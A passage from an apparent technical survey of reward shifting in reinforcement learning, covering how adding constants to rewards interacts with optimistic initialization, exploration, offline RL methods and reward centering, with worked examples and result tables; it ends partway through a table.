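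In a corridor with 20 squares before the goal, suppose one action moves the agent forward a square and the other sends it back to the first square. An agent that chooses at random must pick "forward" 20 times in a row to reach the goal, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. With a reward of −1 per step, a greedy Q-learning agent with γ = 1 and α = 1 needs at most 650 steps.

The figure of 650 comes from adding up the table's entries. No entry falls below its true value, which is minus the number of steps to the goal, and in the corridor these true values add up to −630. The sum of all entries minus the best entry on the agent's current square starts at 0 and falls by 1 with each step, except when the agent resets on the first square and so stays where it is. Those resets add at most 20 steps to the bound.

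Koenig also shows that the goal reward works just as well if the table starts at 1 or 1/γ instead of 0. The starting value of 1/γ follows from the equivalence. Converting action-penalty values to goal-reward values means adding 1/(1 − γ) and then multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, which turns a starting value of 0 into 1/γ.

These bounds count the steps until the agent first reaches the goal, which may be long before it has learned the best route. They assume that actions have no random effects, that the agent always knows its state and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume a greedy agent with a learning rate of 1.

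Optimism is less reliable in random environments. A run of bad luck can push an action's estimated value below its true value, and a greedy agent may then never take that action again to correct the estimate. Koenig concludes that agents in such environments need some other source of exploration, and leaves extending the bounds to future work. In some random environments, even an optimal policy can need exponentially many steps, and no choice of rewards will change that.

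Even where the bounds hold, optimistic Q-learning can waste many steps. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) proved that no algorithm without prior knowledge has a better worst case than order n³. But it also described an agent that explores actions in the same order as Q-learning while remembering a map, which lets it take the shortest known path to the next untried action. This agent never needs more steps than Q-learning. In one family of environments with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while the agent with the map needs at most 3,974.

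### Choosing rewards and starting values together

*Reward function and initial values* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2006) derives rules for tasks with a goal from the first-update condition. The agent gets r_g for reaching the goal and r∞ for every other step. Never reaching the goal is then worth Q∞ = r∞/(1 − γ), and r_g must be larger than this, or the optimal policy will not lead to the goal.

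The starting value Qi determines what the agent does early on. The first update of an entry away from the goal changes it by α(1 − γ)(Q∞ − Qi), which leads to three kinds of behaviour:

- If Qi is above Q∞, visited states become less attractive than new ones. Matignon and colleagues call the result "systematic exploration".
- If Qi equals Q∞, nothing changes, and the agent moves at random.
- If Qi is below Q∞, visited states become more attractive, and the agent ends up "moving round in circles".

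Adding c to every reward raises Q∞ by c/(1 − γ). If Qi stays at 0, a large enough positive constant therefore makes an agent that explored systematically move in circles instead.

Matignon and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Moves went in the intended direction with probability 0.6, so the maze doesn't meet the assumptions of Koenig and Simmons. The agent used α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Averaged over 50 runs, it reached the goal faster in the first trials with positive starting values than with starting values of 0. But it then took more steps per trial for a while because it was still trying alternatives, and higher starting values prolonged this. They reported no results for negative starting values because the agent took too long to reach the goal.

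The second task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The reward was 1 when the pendulum was near the top and 0 otherwise. The task was very hard to learn when every entry in the value table started at 0, and easier when the entries started at 0.1.

Another experiment on the pendulum task used a common reward, the cosine of the pendulum's angle from the top, which is positive in the upper half of the circle and negative in the lower half. The value table started at zero, so the agent explored systematically while the pendulum hung low but moved in circles once it was high, and the result was disappointing. The choice of where to put zero in the reward had the same effect as adding a constant.

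In the maze, the agent did best when its starting values were slightly higher near the goal, which guided its search in that direction. These values were misleading in places, since the maze had dead ends close to the goal, but the agent soon corrected them through experience. A lasting reward for being near the goal caused more trouble, because after a few trials it trapped the agent in the dead ends.

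Some researchers shift rewards to make an agent optimistic. Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Atari games, using Sarsa with each Q-value estimated as a weighted sum of screen features. Setting all the weights to 0 makes every estimate 0, but giving every state the same positive estimate is harder if the number of active features varies. They therefore left the weights at 0 and lowered the rewards, dividing each one by the size of the first non-zero reward and then subtracting 1 − γ. Over an endless run, the discounted subtractions sum to 1, so starting the estimates at 0 is equivalent to expecting one reward of that first size.

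Lower rewards would also have encouraged the agent to end episodes early. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues used the terminal correction for a finite horizon, a final reward equal to the subtractions the agent would otherwise have received up to the maximum episode length.

The experiments compared the method with ordinary Sarsa on two games, with 30 runs each. In *Freeway*, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and an agent that moves at random rarely gets across. Optimism sped up learning there at both learning rates tested. In *Private Eye*, where enemies cause negative rewards, the optimistic agent took much longer to learn that a state was bad.

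### When the agent already has good guidance

Optimism is less useful when the agent already has other guidance about where to go. Müller and Kudenko studied agents that receive potential-based shaping rewards for getting closer to a goal. Such an agent should repeat a step that raises the potential and avoid one that lowers it. But if the values in its table are too optimistic, even a good step lowers that step's entry, and the agent tries every other action before repeating it. If the values are too pessimistic, even a bad step raises its entry, and the agent repeats it.

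They therefore add a bias b to the reward of every ordinary step:

b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

Here Q_init is the starting value of the table and r is the usual reward for an ordinary step. The new reward, r + b, equals (1 − γ)Q_init, the threshold in the first-update condition. An ordinary step then leaves its entry unchanged, apart from the effect of the shaping reward. The bias b enters through the potential, so it is a corrected reward shift with c = b.

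The paper's introductory example shows how sensitive learning can be to the agent's initial action values. In a 25×25 grid, the optimal values served as the potential, so the best action in every state had a shaped reward of 0 and every other action had a negative one. With initial values of −1 or 1, the agent did not learn the task in 100,000 steps. With initial values of 0, it learned quickly but took a long time to become reliable, because untried actions looked as good as the best one. A tiny offset to the initial values solved this. The paper gives the offset as 0.01, but its argument requires initial values slightly below 0, so that the best action's value rises above those of untried actions.

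The main grid experiments used γ = 0.95, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, with a potential based on the distance to the goal. Müller and Kudenko tried two reward schemes and three starting values, for which the formula gives these biases:

| Starting value | Bias with 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | Bias with −1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

With the goal reward, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the bias matched the starting value. It did not improve in that time with any mismatched combination.

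With the step penalty, the matching bias was again the only one that led to the optimal policy, but some of the five runs learned it very quickly and others never did. A bias of 1 at γ = 0.95 adds 20 to the reward on the last step. Episodes stopped after 250 steps, and Müller and Kudenko treated this cut-off as an ending, so an agent could receive the extra 20 on whatever square it occupied at that moment. Some agents then kept returning to that square. Müller and Kudenko suggest longer episodes, which would make this less likely. Treating the cut-off as a truncation, with no terminal correction, should remove the false reward altogether.

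Some runs with the step penalty and a mismatched bias started to improve towards the end. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to optimism. In their explanation, the negative rewards made the agents explore systematically, which was slower than following the guidance but eventually helped.

Müller and Kudenko also tested the bias with deep Q-learning, using ten training runs per setting and γ = 0.99. The outputs of untrained networks mostly lay between −1 and 1. Because these outputs can change for unvisited states at any time, they ignored them and looked only at whether the bias cancelled the usual reward.

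In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and gets a reward of 1 per step until the pole tilts too far or the cart leaves the track. The potential was higher when the pole was more upright. With a bias of 0 or below, the shaped agents learned faster and ended with better policies than agents without shaping, and the exact value made little difference. With any positive bias, the shaped agents failed almost completely.

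This fits the first-update condition, but the terminal correction could also explain it. At γ = 0.99, a bias of 1 adds 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls, and a bias of −1 subtracts 100. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It receives a reward of −1 per step, and episodes are cut off after 200 steps. The shaping potential was the car's speed. Only biases of 0 and 1 led to policies that solved the task reliably, and the best policies came from a bias of 1, which cancels the step penalty. Unlike in the grid, the agents did not get stuck at cut-off states. In both tasks, every agent with a bias also received shaping rewards, so the results do not show the effect of a constant alone.

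### When does the effect wear off?

In a discounted task with finitely many states and actions, Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values from any starting table if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A corrected shift therefore cannot change what the agent eventually learns. An agent that chooses all its actions at random also collects the same experience whatever the constant is.

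Random exploration can correct a bad start on the lever machine. Suppose the agent with c = +1 has settled on the left lever, with an entry of 10, and now explores with ε = 0.1. Each random pull of the right lever has a target of 1.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5. With α = 0.5, the right entry rises from 0 to 5.25, 7.88, 9.19, 9.84 and then 10.17, passing the left entry, so the agent switches after five pulls. It pulls the right lever about once every 20 steps, so switching takes about 100 steps. With α = 0.1, it would take 29 pulls, or about 580 steps.

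Recovery takes longer when γ is close to 1. By the first-update formula of Matignon and colleagues, an ordinary step closes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of the gap between the starting value and Q∞. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that fraction is one thousandth.

More randomness helps little when the goal is far away, as in the 20-square corridor, where a fully random agent needs about 2.1 million steps. If the rewards must be shifted by c and the agent learns with a table, starting every entry at c/(1 − γ) instead of 0 cancels the effect on exploration from the first step, as long as the shift includes the terminal correction in tasks that end.

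## Do neural networks respond to the constant in the same way?

A newly initialized deep Q-network outputs values near 0 for every state and action, like a table filled with zeros. A reward shift therefore makes its starting values optimistic or pessimistic in the same way. The two differ from the first update, because correcting the network's output for one state also changes its outputs for states the agent has never visited, so optimism about those states can disappear before the agent tries them.

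### The equivalence carries over, but the starting values do not last

The proof that a shift is equivalent to a different starting table also works for a deep Q-network. Suppose network A learns from r + c and network B learns from r. B starts as a copy of A, except that each output bias, a number the last layer adds to its result, is lower by k = c/(1 − γ), so all of B's Q-values start k below A's. The constants cancel as before, so both networks have the same error. The change to each weight depends on the error and the other weights, but not on the output biases, so both networks make the same updates and the gap stays at k. In tasks that end, the proof again requires the terminal correction. It fails if training pulls the biases towards 0.

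So a shift still sets the starting values exactly, but the estimates of untried actions can now change before those actions are tried. Suppose each step brings a reward of −1 and all estimates start at 0. In a table with α = 0.5, the first try of an action lowers its entry to −0.5, which leaves the untried actions ahead by 0.5. If a network instead moves an untried action's estimate 90% as much as the tried action's, the untried estimate drops to −0.45 and is ahead by only 0.05. The untrained networks of Müller and Kudenko had outputs mostly between −1 and 1, so random differences could easily hide a lead that small.

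A larger shift does not solve this. With c = −1 and γ = 0.99, every value in an endless task falls by 100. A network can fit most of that drop by lowering its output biases, which lowers the estimates for all states, including states the agent has not visited.

*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, by Rashid, Peng and colleagues, illustrates the problem with ten small networks whose output biases start at 3. After training on the same few data points, the networks gave very different outputs away from those points, so it was unpredictable whether an unvisited state would still have a high estimated value.

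### Keeping the optimism outside the network

Rashid and colleagues leave the network's starting values alone and add a separate bonus to its output:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and C and M are positive constants. With C = 1 and M = 2, the bonus is 1 for an untried action, 0.25 after one try and less than 0.01 after ten. The bonus depends only on the counts, so training the network cannot erase it. The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to compute targets, which also encourages it to return to states with untried actions. When the states are images, which rarely repeat exactly, the method counts coarser versions of them.

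The first test was a chain of 100 states. The agent started near the left end and had 109 steps per episode. It could collect a reward of 0.001 for moving left at the left end or 1 for moving right at the right end. The action that moved it right varied from state to state. The agent with the bonus learned to reach the right end, but an agent with a novelty reward and no bonus on untried actions did not do so reliably.

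Rashid and colleagues also subtracted 0.1, 1 or 10 from every reward on the chain. All of the agents trained this way failed to find the large reward and settled for the small one. Starting the output biases at 1 and adding the novelty reward worked much better.

The equivalence implies that those two tests covered different ranges. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.1 from every reward corresponds to starting the biases at 10, and subtracting 10 to starting them at 1,000 (ignoring how the code handled the cut-off after 109 steps). The bias of 1 that worked corresponds to subtracting 0.01, a tenth of the smallest constant tested. The chain results therefore show that large shifts fail, but a smaller one might have worked.

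The second test was a maze that the agent saw as a 24×24 image, with a reward of 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Neither subtracting a constant nor raising the output biases had much effect. Only agents with the count-based bonus found the goal, even though the others also received a novelty reward or used another exploration method. The third test was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which gives very few rewards. The full method reliably explored 12 rooms in 12.5 million steps, more than any of the other methods tested.

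### Positive shifts for caution, negative shifts for curiosity

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about plain shifts in *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL*, which first circulated as *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. They assume that a network's outputs stay near 0 for states and actions unlike those in its training data. A positive constant c then raises the values of familiar actions towards c/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers them to unfamiliar ones. A negative constant lowers the values of familiar actions, which makes unfamiliar ones more attractive.

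The first application is offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. If the network overrates an unrecorded action, the maximum in the Q-learning target selects the overrated value, and the agent can't try the action to correct the mistake. A positive shift should help by making unrecorded actions look bad.

Sun and colleagues tested this with two offline algorithms. BCQ restricts the agent to actions similar to the recorded ones, and CQL raises the values of recorded actions and lowers those of others. The experiments used 10,000 recorded transitions and ten runs per setting. Sun and colleagues added the shift to the algorithms' original code and changed nothing else. In the table, "expert" data come from a well-trained policy and "medium" data from a mediocre one.

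| Algorithm and data | Effect of positive shifts |
|---|---|
| BCQ | +8, +20 and +50 all improved performance |
| CQL, Hopper expert | all three made learning more stable; +8 also kept early learning fast |
| CQL, Hopper medium | +1 worked better than +8, and larger constants hurt |
| CQL, Walker medium | +50 worked much better than +8 |

Negative shifts made learning worse. At γ = 0.99, a shift changes the values in an endless task by 100 times its size, so a shift of 8 raises them by 800 and a shift of 50 by 5,000.

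The second application is learning by interaction in five simulated robot tasks. Sun and colleagues started from TD3, an algorithm that trains a policy network with the help of Q-networks. They trained three Q-networks on the same experience, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random each episode to guide the policy. This beat ordinary TD3 in all five tasks. In most tasks it also beat three unshifted Q-networks, a more informative comparison because the number of networks is the same. Using seven networks, or shifts of up to ±1, made little difference.

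Single shifts had larger effects in two harder tasks, with eight runs each. In a version of HalfCheetah that rewards only substantial forward movement, a shift of −0.5 sped up learning and +0.5 slowed it. In Humanoid, a shift of −5 raised the final score by about 60%, while +5 slowed learning and lowered the score. In two robot-arm tasks that normally give −1 per step and 0 at the goal, changing the rewards to 0 and +1 made learning much slower.

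### Why a novelty bonus can discourage exploration

The third application was deep Q-learning on Mountain Car and four small grid tasks from the MiniGrid collection. A shift of −0.5 improved on plain deep Q-learning.

Sun and colleagues also tested random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to copy its outputs on the states the agent visits. The copy is less accurate for unfamiliar states, so the difference between the two outputs measures novelty.

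Deep Q-learning performed worse with this bonus than without it. The bonus lies between 0 and 1 and starts close to 1 everywhere, so at first it acts as a positive shift and leads a greedy agent to repeat the first action it tries. The agent would receive a large bonus for a different action only after trying it.

Subtracting 1 from the bonus, so that it was never positive, made the agent explore better than plain deep Q-learning instead of worse. Subtracting 1.5 worked better still. Subtracting 5 or 10 slowed learning because the agent spent too much of its limited time exploring.

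This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the novelty signal. As states become familiar, the bonus shrinks and the extra reward settles near −1 or −1.5 per step. The comparison included plain deep Q-learning with a shift of −0.5, but not with −1 or −1.5, so some of the gain may come from the larger penalty per step.

### Other explanations for these results

Müller and Kudenko object to the missing terminal correction, which matters in Hopper and Walker because a fall ends the episode. In Hopper, the agent receives an alive bonus of 1 per step plus a reward for forward speed. If the program sets the value after a fall to 0, adding 8 to every reward raises the alive bonus to 9, and a large enough negative shift would make an early fall the best outcome.

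Sun and colleagues' printed algorithm for the three-network method doesn't treat the end of an episode separately. It also leaves out the discount factor, so it may be a simplified version of the program they ran. In their offline tests, positive shifts helped and negative ones hurt. If those tests treated a fall as the end of the episode, as is usual, the reward for staying up would explain this result as well as caution about unrecorded actions does.

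The Humanoid result has a similar alternative explanation. A shift of −5 exactly cancels the robot's alive bonus, and removing that bonus also helped the random-search method described earlier. The 60% gain could come from removing the incentive to stand still, from optimism, or from both.

HalfCheetah provides cleaner evidence that the constant affects exploration, because its episodes always have the same length, so the shift cannot change the best policy. Positive and negative constants still had opposite effects on learning, as Sun and colleagues predicted.

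Their theory of how shifts combine rests on stronger assumptions. They argue that a weighted average of two networks with different shifts behaves like one network with the average shift. An equal average of networks shifted by +0.5 and −0.5 would then behave like a network with no shift. The proof assumes that each estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a fixed target at every update. The remaining errors then depend linearly on the starting values, so they average in the same way as the shifts.

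In deep Q-learning, the target keeps changing and contains a maximum, and the maximum of an average can differ from the average of the maximums. If one network rates two actions 1 and 3 and another rates them 3 and 1, each has a maximum of 3, but their average rates both actions 2. The three-network method doesn't depend on the averaging result, because it picks one network at a time.

Sun and colleagues also give no rule for choosing the constant, and they list this as an open problem in their code repository. Their constants range from −10 to +50, and +8 helped on some data but was worse than +1 on others.

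Task size may partly explain why Sun and colleagues disagree with Rashid and colleagues about negative shifts. Sun and colleagues used small grids, mostly less than ten squares across, and their agents initially acted at random 90% of the time. An agent can explore such a grid before the network's optimism fades. On the 100-state chain, the shifted agents acted at random only 1% of the time and had to make nearly a hundred correct moves in a row.

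### Later uses of reward shifting

*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) later used reward shifting to help an agent escape from mediocre policies. The agent controls a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of bits, choosing how many candidate strings to create in each round. The agent learns with double deep Q-learning, a variant that reduces overestimation of action values by choosing the best next action with one network and evaluating it with another.

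*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* extended the work by setting the constant from statistics of the rewards, so nobody has to tune it for each string length. The resulting policies performed about as well as policies derived from theory and needed far less training than an earlier tuning method.

In that paper, learning worked best with γ = 1, where no terminal correction exists. A negative constant then penalises the agent by the same amount for every round, however many candidates the round tests. This would favour testing more candidates per round, which tends to find the string in fewer rounds but with more tests overall. The learned policies still did well, so any distortion was evidently tolerable.

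*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added −100 or +100 to every reward in simulated robot tasks. Algorithms with reward centering, which learns the common offset separately, were not sensitive to these shifts at all.

### Why offline researchers subtract 1 in AntMaze

Under Sun and colleagues' rule, a positive shift is the cautious choice for offline learning, but negative shifts are common in practice. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, and the recorded rewards are 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced the IQL algorithm and subtracted 1 from these rewards, as the creators of the data had suggested, making them 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere.

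*Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (2023) reports that CQL also does this, and applies the same change to its own method and two others for a fair comparison. IQL scored a total of 378 over six AntMaze tasks, compared with 304 for CQL and at most 164 for the other methods. These scores do not show how much the subtraction contributed, because the comparison does not include IQL without it.

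If reaching the goal ends the episode, the subtraction does more than shift the values. Suppose the robot is d steps from the goal. Before the change, the value of going straight there is γᵈ⁻¹. Afterwards it is

−(1 + γ + … + γᵈ⁻²) = (γᵈ⁻¹ − 1)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, this equals 100 times the old value, minus 100. Subtracting 1 without the terminal correction therefore has the same effect as multiplying the goal reward by 100 and then applying a corrected shift of −1. The policies keep the same ranking, but the differences between their values become 100 times larger.

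That strongly affects IQL, which trains its policy to copy recorded actions and gives better ones more weight. The weight is an exponential function of the action's advantage, the amount by which its value exceeds the value of the state. In AntMaze, IQL first multiplies the advantage by 10. With the original rewards, wasting one step when the goal is 100 steps away lowers the value by about 0.0037, so the better action gets only e^0.037, or about 1.04, times the weight of the worse one. After the subtraction, the difference is 0.37 and the ratio of the weights is e^3.7, or about 40, although IQL caps very large weights. A corrected shift would leave the ratio unchanged once the values had been learned.

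*Reinformer* (2024), which predicts actions from sequences of past states, actions and returns, multiplies the AntMaze rewards by 100 and sometimes adds 1. On one dataset, adding 1 prevented a numerical failure: the score was undefined without the 1 and 65.8 with it. On the other three datasets, the scores with and without it were 84.4 and 85, 13.2 and 11.4, and 10.6 and 7.2, all within the reported variation. Because the rewards are multiplied first, adding 1 is equivalent to adding only 0.01 to the original rewards, so this is a weak test of positive shifts.

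### Why both signs can be right

The two practices fit together once we separate unrecorded actions from endings. Suppose the original rewards are close to 0 and γ = 0.99. A shift then has the following effect on an agent's estimates:

| Estimated value | c = +1 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| continuing for ever as in the data | about 100 | about −100 |
| an unrecorded action, if the network's output is still near 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
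| after termination | 0 | 0 |

A positive constant makes unrecorded actions and endings look bad, and a negative constant does the opposite. In Hopper, the agent should avoid unrecorded actions and endings, so a positive constant helps in both cases. In AntMaze, the agent should avoid unrecorded actions but reach the goal, which ends the episode, so either sign has the wrong effect on one of them.

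IQL never uses the values of unrecorded actions during training, and CQL lowers those values with a penalty. With either method, the constant can therefore be negative to favour reaching the goal, without leading the agent to choose unrecorded actions.

The middle row of the table is also the least certain. A network trained to output about 100 for every recorded action may output about 100 for unrecorded ones too, for the same reason that optimism fades in Rashid and colleagues' experiments. So a positive shift produces caution less reliably than an explicit penalty does.

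### Offline agents that learn from wrong rewards

An explicit penalty can matter more than the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards: all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the original rewards with their signs reversed. Many of these agents still behaved well.

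They attribute this to offline algorithms' pessimism about anything the data do not cover, which gives the agent an incentive to stay within the data for as long as possible. They call this incentive the "survival instinct". It produces good behaviour if the longest recordings are also the best ones, as in Hopper, where a robot following a bad policy soon falls.

The table shows how many steps the robot stayed up after training on the medium Hopper data, out of a maximum of 1,000. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average. ATAC and PSPI are algorithms with proven guarantees of pessimism.

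| Algorithm | True reward | All 0 | Random | Reversed | True reward, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 | 840 |
| PSPI | 907 | 898 | 993 | 908 | 834 |
| IQL | 571 | 539 | 595 | 631 | 446 |
| CQL | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 | 504 |

With reversed rewards, the robot is penalized at every step for hopping well, yet ATAC kept it hopping almost to the limit. This was possible because, for the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the robot fell. Otherwise the data would have included falling as a way to end the episode, and the agent could have fallen while staying within the data. Without those transitions, a recording that led to a fall stops before it, and pessimism leads the agent to assign a low value to the unknown future.

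The last column shows the effect of removing the falls while keeping the true rewards. Removing them made little difference to ATAC and PSPI, but IQL and CQL did much worse on several datasets. On expert Hopper data, CQL's average episode shrank from 907 steps to 18. Li and colleagues also used true scores to choose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and type of reward, which someone without the true rewards could not do.

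In another experiment, Li and colleagues used 15 robot-arm tasks that the agent should finish quickly. They shifted and rescaled the true rewards to lie between −1 and 0 and treated reaching the goal as termination. Failed attempts were cut off after 500 steps. Random and reversed rewards were never negative, so failed attempts generally earned more in total than successful ones. With these rewards, ATAC and PSPI still succeeded about as often as an agent that copied the recorded actions, or more often, on most tasks. Because the data for failed attempts stopped without a termination, strong pessimism about what came next outweighed the extra reward for taking longer.

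Negative rewards need not weaken this pessimism. In these tasks γ was 0.998, so the lowest possible value with rewards between −1 and 0 is −500. ATAC and PSPI allow targets as low as −1,000, so they can still rate unrecorded behaviour below everything in the data.

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found a milder form of the same robustness. Replacing 30% of the rewards in one part of its data with random numbers between −1 and 1 made little difference. The paper suggests the survival instinct as a reason, but the other 70% of the rewards were intact, so the agents may have averaged out the noise.

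Li and colleagues' results also make Sun and colleagues' offline gains harder to interpret. In the medium Hopper data, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, so any change that keeps the robot up longer will raise its score, whether it works by discouraging unrecorded actions or by rewarding staying up. HalfCheetah would be a better test, because a constant cannot reward survival when every episode lasts 1,000 steps. In Li and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour.

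## What does the constant do to value estimates and learning speed?

Adding a positive constant to every reward also raises Q-values, which can slow learning even when the best policy stays the same. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward in a continuing task adds 100 to every Q-value, while the Q-values of competing actions may differ by as little as 0.1.

Suppose two actions are worth 5.0 and 5.1, and a network's estimates can be off by up to 0.5% of the true value. The errors are then below 0.03, so the better action still gets the higher estimate. If the constant raises both values by 100, to 105.0 and 105.1, the errors can reach about 0.53. The network may then estimate the worse action at 105.5 and the better one at 104.6.

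Errors don't have to grow in proportion to the values, because a network that kept the whole offset in its output biases would be as accurate as before. But training changes the other weights too. In one step of plain gradient descent, the last layer's weights change the output by |h|² times as much as the bias does, where |h|² is the sum of the squares of that layer's inputs. If |h|² = 9, the bias accounts for only a tenth of the change in output due to the last layer. The rest depends on the layer's inputs, which vary from state to state, so the network learns more of the offset in some states than in others.

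### How long does the offset take to learn?

Suppose every entry in a Q-table is too low by the same amount e, and one sweep updates every entry once. The next state's value is too low by e, so the target is too low by γe. The entry itself is too low by e, which makes the Q-learning error e − γe = (1 − γ)e. The update removes a fraction α of this and leaves

e × [1 − α(1 − γ)]

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each sweep leaves 99.9% of the error, so the error halves in about 693 sweeps.

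Deep Q-learning programs usually compute their targets with a target network, an older copy of the network that they update at intervals. If the target network's estimates are too low by e and the network fits its targets perfectly before each update, its outputs end up too low by γe. The error shrinks by the factor γ per target update, so at γ = 0.99 it halves in about 69 updates. The table shows how both times grow with γ, for a shift of c = 1 and estimates that start too low by the whole offset.

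| γ | Offset | Sweeps to halve the error (α = 0.1) | Target updates to halve it | Target updates until it is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 69 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 693 | 69 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,931 | 693 | 9,206 |

With one target update every 1,000 steps, the last figure amounts to about 9.2 million steps.

These calculations assume that the task never ends, that all estimates are wrong by the same amount and that the updates contain no noise. If episodes last at most N steps, N perfectly fitted target updates are enough to correct the estimates, because the value after termination stays at 0 and correct values spread backwards from there.

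An error in the value estimates can affect the agent's choices only if it differs between actions. It does differ during learning, because the agent tries some actions more often than others and their estimates take in the offset sooner. If one estimate includes 50 of the offset of 100 and another includes 49, the offset creates a gap of 1 between them, ten times the true difference of 0.1. Early in training, this unevenness also affects which actions the agent explores.

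### Every average reward creates an offset

An added constant is only one source of a large offset. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a result that Blackwell proved in 1962, which splits a policy's value in a continuing task into three parts:

V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + relative value of s + remainder

Here r̄ is the policy's average reward per step, which must be the same from every starting state. The relative value is the expected undiscounted sum of future differences between the reward and r̄. The remainder shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1.

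Naik and colleagues give an example that cycles through three states, from A to B to C and back to A. The step from A to B earns 3 and the other two earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 per step.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| value, γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| the same minus 10 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| the same minus 100 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
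| relative value | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the values about ten times larger but hardly changes the differences between states. Adding c to every reward raises r̄ by c, so the r̄/(1 − γ) part of each value grows by c/(1 − γ) and the other two parts stay the same.

### Subtracting the average reward

Reward centering removes the first part by subtracting an estimate b of the average reward from every reward. In its simple form, b is a running average:

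b ← b + β(r − b)

The step size β sets how quickly b follows the rewards. How long b takes to settle doesn't depend on γ, so the agent no longer has to learn the offset through thousands of bootstrapped updates.

The running average tracks the rewards of the policy that collects the data, which may differ from the policy whose values the agent is learning. Naik and colleagues tested this on a row of seven states. Leaving the right end earned 7, leaving the left end earned 1, and both exits led back to the middle. The policy being evaluated moved left or right with equal probability and earned 0.25 per step on average. When the data came from a policy that moved right 70% of the time, the running average settled near 0.5.

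An error of k in b leaves an offset of k/(1 − γ) in the values. At γ = 0.99, the estimate of 0.5 leaves an offset of about −25, equal in size to the +25 offset without centering. The error in the learned values therefore fell at first, rose sharply once b passed 0.25, and then fell again as the values adapted to the wrong average.

The second form adds ηαδ to b after each step, where δ is the centered Q-learning error. If b is too low for the current Q-values, the errors tend to be positive and push b up. Because δ uses the maximum Q-value in the next state, b approximates the average reward of the greedy policy, not of the policy collecting the data. On the seven states, this form gave a much better estimate than the running average, and the values improved more smoothly. De Asis and colleagues later extended the rule to tasks that end.

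A simplified case shows how much time this saves. Suppose every reward is c, the table has n entries that all equal x, and x and b both start at 0. Since b equals η times the sum of the entries, b = ηnx and

δ = c − ηnx + γx − x = c − (1 − γ + ηn)x

The entries therefore settle at c/(1 − γ + ηn) instead of c/(1 − γ). With n = 100 entries, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, they settle at 0.99c instead of 100c. Each sweep multiplies the distance to this final value by 1 − α(1 − γ + ηn). At α = 0.1, this factor is 0.899, so the distance halves in about 7 sweeps, compared with 693 without the ηn term.

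In this example, b ends at 99% of the average reward. Naik and colleagues derive the same fraction, ηn/(1 − γ + ηn), for tasks where the optimal policy visits all state-action pairs equally often. They offer it as a rule of thumb because the limit of b is hard to interpret in general. Tabular Q-learning with this form of centering still converges to Q-values that rank the actions correctly.

Centering also makes it easier to change γ during training. In the three-state example, going from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 raises every ordinary value by about 900, and the agent would have to relearn them all. With centering, it only has to replace b/(1 − 0.99) with b/(1 − 0.999) and make small corrections to the rest.

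Some transitions cover more than one step. *ReBound* (2026) trains an agent to drive fast without ending the task at a collision, so one transition may include the whole recovery. For a transition of L steps, it subtracts b(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ), which is b times the discounted length. For a ten-step recovery at γ = 0.99, it subtracts about 9.56b. Subtracting b only once would make recoveries look better or worse than ordinary driving, depending on the sign of b.

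### Q-learning with shifted rewards

Naik and colleagues compared Q-learning with and without centering on four continuing tasks. They added several constants to the rewards, then subtracted them before comparing scores.

| Task | How the agent stores Q-values | Constants added | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept or reject jobs for a group of servers | table | ±4, ±8 | 50 |
| push a puck to changing goals | weighted sum of features | ±4, ±8 | 20 |
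| swing a pendulum up and balance it | deep Q-network | ±6, ±12 | 15 |
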